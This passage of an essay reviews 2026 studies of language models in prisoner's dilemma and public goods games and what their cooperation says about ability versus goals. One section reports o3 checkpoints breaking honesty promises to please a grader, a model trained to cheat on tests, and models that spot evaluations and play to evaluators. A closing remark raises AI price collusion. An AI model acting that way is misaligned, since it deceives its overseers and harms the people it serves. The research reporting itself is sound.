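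*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games tested cooperation. They included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. The prompts explained the rules in words, stated the number of rounds (usually ten), listed the results so far and gave the options neutral labels such as J and F.

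Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played against one another, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Nine larger models played only against the fixed strategies, once in each game.

The models were about as good as one another at games that reward coordination or thinking ahead, but they differed much more in how often they cooperated. In the coordination games, they matched their partner's choice in 62% to 85% of rounds. In the cooperation games, they cooperated at rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso measures this variation as the standard deviation across models divided by the mean. It is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth (how many steps of other players' reasoning a model anticipates), and about 0.5 for cooperation.

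This pattern is more direct evidence about whether ability and goals are independent than the Warwick data are. Any link between ability and conduct among the Warwick students might depend on something specific to humans, whereas developers can in principle change a model's conduct without changing its skill. Skill at these games is also closer than a Raven score to what Bostrom means by intelligence. If models with similar skill cooperate at very different rates, skill does not determine how much an agent cooperates.

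Affonso found no detectable difference in strategic competence between cheap and expensive models, even though the most expensive cost about 30 times as much per game as the cheapest. Those models differ a great deal in ability on other tasks, so the competence tests probably miss much of the variation in ability. Results based on these tests therefore do not establish that ability and cooperation are unrelated.

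### Developer or ability

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. However, cooperation rates overlap between developers, ranging from 39% to 72% for Anthropic's six models, 2% to 54% for OpenAI's eight and 8% to 57% for Google's six. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models in the published rates, but sorting the 25 models at random into seven groups of the same sizes as the developers' would account for about 25% on average.

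The nine larger models provide better evidence, because they all faced the same fixed strategies. Each of the four Anthropic models cooperated more than any of the five models from OpenAI and Google. If the developer made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

Ability does not predict cooperation consistently. As models became more capable, cooperation fell among OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose among Google's "Flash" models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. The larger models also changed in both directions. Cooperation rose from 23% for GPT-5.3 to 48% for GPT-5.4 but fell from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

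Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones do seem to cooperate more. The two versions of its small Haiku model cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models about 70%. Part of this gap comes from their partners, which had cooperated in about half of the preceding rounds for Haiku and 72% for Opus 4.6. If Haiku had met partners like those of Opus and responded to each move as it usually did, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first, compared with 68% for Opus. This suggests that about half of the gap is due to the partners, though the calculation is rough because how a partner plays depends partly on how the model treats it.

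Affonso also compared three models with counterparts that reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions did better on strategic depth in all three pairs, but cooperation changed in no consistent direction. It was 0.5 points lower with reasoning for Haiku, 2 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 points higher for the DeepSeek models.

### The last round

Because the models knew when the game would end, the last round resembles a one-shot game. These are the percentages of rounds in which five of the models cooperated:

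| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro played much as a capable, selfish player would. In the standard version of the game, players scored 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. With this scoring, the best strategy against tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano defected in almost every round, which loses most of the points available against tit for tat.

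Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating when it had nothing to gain. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a final goal, or "terminal value", for this model, and notes that its written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But a model that played tit for tat and ignored the ending would produce the same figures. Affonso accepts that the design cannot rule out the possibility that the model simply tends not to apply backward induction.

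### Models with instructions to earn points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. It told each model to maximize its own points in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player names a price and gains by slightly undercutting the other.

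When the models played each game once, all except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. This may not have been kindness, because in some cases its reasoning identified the action that would earn more, and it then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation in a model's own interest. Under repetition, the same models kept playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each model could see its new partner's past moves. A fuller version also showed how earlier partners had behaved toward others. Under mediation, models could let a third party choose for them according to a published rule, such as cooperating only if every model had let it choose. Under contracts,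 models could agree to payments that depended on what each did.

In this table, 0 means the earnings from universal defection and 1 the earnings from universal cooperation:

| Arrangement | Average across all pairings | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
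| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Without repetition, mediation or contracts, this process removed the few cooperators. With any of these arrangements, it removed the models that played badly, and the rest cooperated almost completely. Selection for self-interest can therefore produce cooperation or defection, depending on the rules.

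The models mostly justified their choices by their own earnings, even when they cooperated. The given-ends reading predicts this for capable agents with a selfish goal, but here the researchers had supplied the goal. A model that defects after being told to maximize its points is following the instruction, so these results show how well it pursues an assigned goal and very little about what it would pursue without one.

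The models did not calculate their self-interest perfectly either. In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation, yet reputation worked poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models under the reputation arrangements even cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what we would expect from self-interested players.

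Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both studies. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 69% of the time, always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated in about a third of last rounds. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, it almost always defected. The games and prompts differed in several ways, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them, but a model's cooperation rate in one experiment is clearly a poor guide to how it will act in another.

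Information about the partner can matter as much as the rules. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports on nine models playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt stated how similar the partner was, they switched to full cooperation once the stated similarity reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

This resembles Hofstadter's superrationality. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in *CoopEval* (2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting on a cooperator), superrational reasoning favors cooperation if the chance that both players choose alike is above 75%. But a similarity score doesn't give that probability, and some models cooperated when told only that a score existed and was unavailable. They may have been responding to the hint that similarity mattered.

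### Free-riding reasoners and generous small models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a more worrying conclusion about ability. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the total equally, so in a group of seven, a contributor got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave. Players could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

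The prompt gave the models no goal. The conventional models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B) on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Some of their explanations openly recommended free-riding, or benefiting from the pool without paying into it.

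But reasoning itself may not have been the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, which had trained them differently from its older models. o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, although the last figure comes from a single run. Affonso's three pairs show no consistent effect of reasoning, and in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning. The way OpenAI trained those particular models seems a better explanation than a general rule that reasoning makes agents selfish.

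Free-riding also did the models little good. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if none did. Copies of o1-mini earned 39.8 on average and copies of GPT-4o 48.1. A single free-rider in a generous group earns more, but every player in these groups was a copy of the same model. Stronger reasoning did not reliably lead these models to the higher payoff from cooperating.

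*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five models with human results from an earlier 100-round experiment and found that some small open models cooperated more than people. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma cooperated in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

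Gao and Raffo told the models to act as human decision-makers but to aim only to maximize their points. With changing partners, Qwen earned 300 points from 100 rounds of mutual cooperation. Its partners had no memory and could not have punished defection, so it could have earned 400 by defecting every time. That looks more like poor pursuit of the stated goal than generosity. Qwen may even have chosen the cooperative option for its label, which was always "Blue". Each model also played only one run in each condition.

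The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results:

| Study | Game | Goal in the prompt | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | Mostly ten rounds, with a known end | None described | 1.5% to 71.5% |
| Tewolde and colleagues | One round, no added arrangement | Own points | Near zero, except GPT-4o |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 15 rounds, with optional rewards and punishments | None | 27% to 63% of tokens for reasoning models, 69% to 94% for others |
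| Gao and Raffo | 100 rounds, fixed or changing partners | Own points, as a human | 28% to 100% |

Defection earns the most points in a one-shot game, and the newer models defected when told to earn points. Defection was also the best strategy in Gao and Raffo's games, where partners changed, but the models they tested were smaller and older, and most kept cooperating. Among models told to maximize their points, cooperating when defection would earn more is often a sign of weaker ability. Where researchers set no goal, the differences between models probably reflect training more than ability.

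### Comparing versions of the same model

Comparing versions of the same model separates ability from training more cleanly. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions from each of seven families of open models: a base version trained only to predict text, a version also trained to imitate good example answers, and a version with further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. They were told to aim for long-run payoffs and that there was a 99% chance of another round.

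Further training reduced cooperation. In one game, each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. When players could see up to 40 past rounds, base models cooperated about 54% of the time on average, compared with 14% after training on examples and 10% after later training on preferences or rewards. Most of the drop therefore came during the training on examples.

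The base versions may not have been more generous, however. They cooperated just as often when the total benefit to others was 1.1 times the cost as when it was 2.4 times, which suggests that the payoffs had little effect on their choices. In most of the other games, further training made cooperation more sensitive to costs and benefits. So the training seems to have changed both how well the models understood the game and how readily they cooperated. It did not make them better at the goal in the prompt, because mutual cooperation would have earned more.

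*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, comes closer to changing cooperation without changing general ability. It found that showing models more of their past games reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. One model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation fell in all four games, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in a public goods game.

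With 80 rounds visible, the trained model's cooperation rate was 15 to 79 percentage points higher, depending on the game. The improvement extended to three games that were not in the training examples, and the researchers report no loss of general ability on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding. A small amount of training therefore changed cooperation substantially while leaving general ability about the same. It is less clear what the model learned. It may simply have learned to cooperate, since about 98% of the chosen examples ended in cooperation. If it learned to think further ahead, it improved at planning, which would again fit the given-ends reading.

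### A change of target during training

Training can also change what a model pursues while making it more capable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The paper investigates whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever it expected the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward.

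Doing what the grader rewards and doing what OpenAI's leaders prefer usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers created a conflict between them. They trained one copy of each saved version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

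An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if, according to its documents, the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. On coding tasks, the influence of documents about other conflicts, such as one between users and developers, changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, those documents should also have had more influence.

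In this run, the tendency to please the grader seems to have grown along with ability. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning, which favors working out what a grader wants because doing so earns high scores on many kinds of task. More capable models may also find this strategy sooner. Ability and goals could therefore be correlated across real AI systems because the same training affects both, even if neither requires the other. Different training could produce a different correlation. For example, when other researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the grader's influence on it rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

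This kind of value change has little in common with the widening concern for others that Pinker and Railton describe. It may also leave the model's final goal unchanged. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Their method does not distinguish between these motives.

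### What a model's choices reveal about its goals

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the models they tested did best in that game. Neutral labels hide the game's name, but a model could still recognize the standard textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A model that plays tit for tat may be repeating famous advice, which would show neither skill at working out a strategy nor concern for its partner.

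Unlike the Warwick students, who could spend their winnings, a model only reads a description of points it cannot use, and its partner is often a few lines of code. Even a kind agent would have no reason to give anything up if it understood this. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which models' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing. Since such contributions benefit nobody, they cannot come from weighing benefits to others.

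Models may also behave as they think the experimenter wants. Højmark and colleagues put the grader's wishes into training documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In some of their examples, models did recognize such a test and sided with the user because they expected evaluators to approve. A model could cooperate in a familiar moral dilemma for the same reason.

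Even sincere cooperation between AI models may not benefit anyone else. Two models that set prices for rival companies could cooperate by keeping prices high. A high cooperation rate therefore does not show that a model has good values.

If a model had a final goal of treating its partner well, it should still do so when the wording changes, the game is unfamiliar or the instructions do not mention kindness. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not run those tests at scale, so nobody yet knows whether Claude would still cooperate in the last round under those changes.
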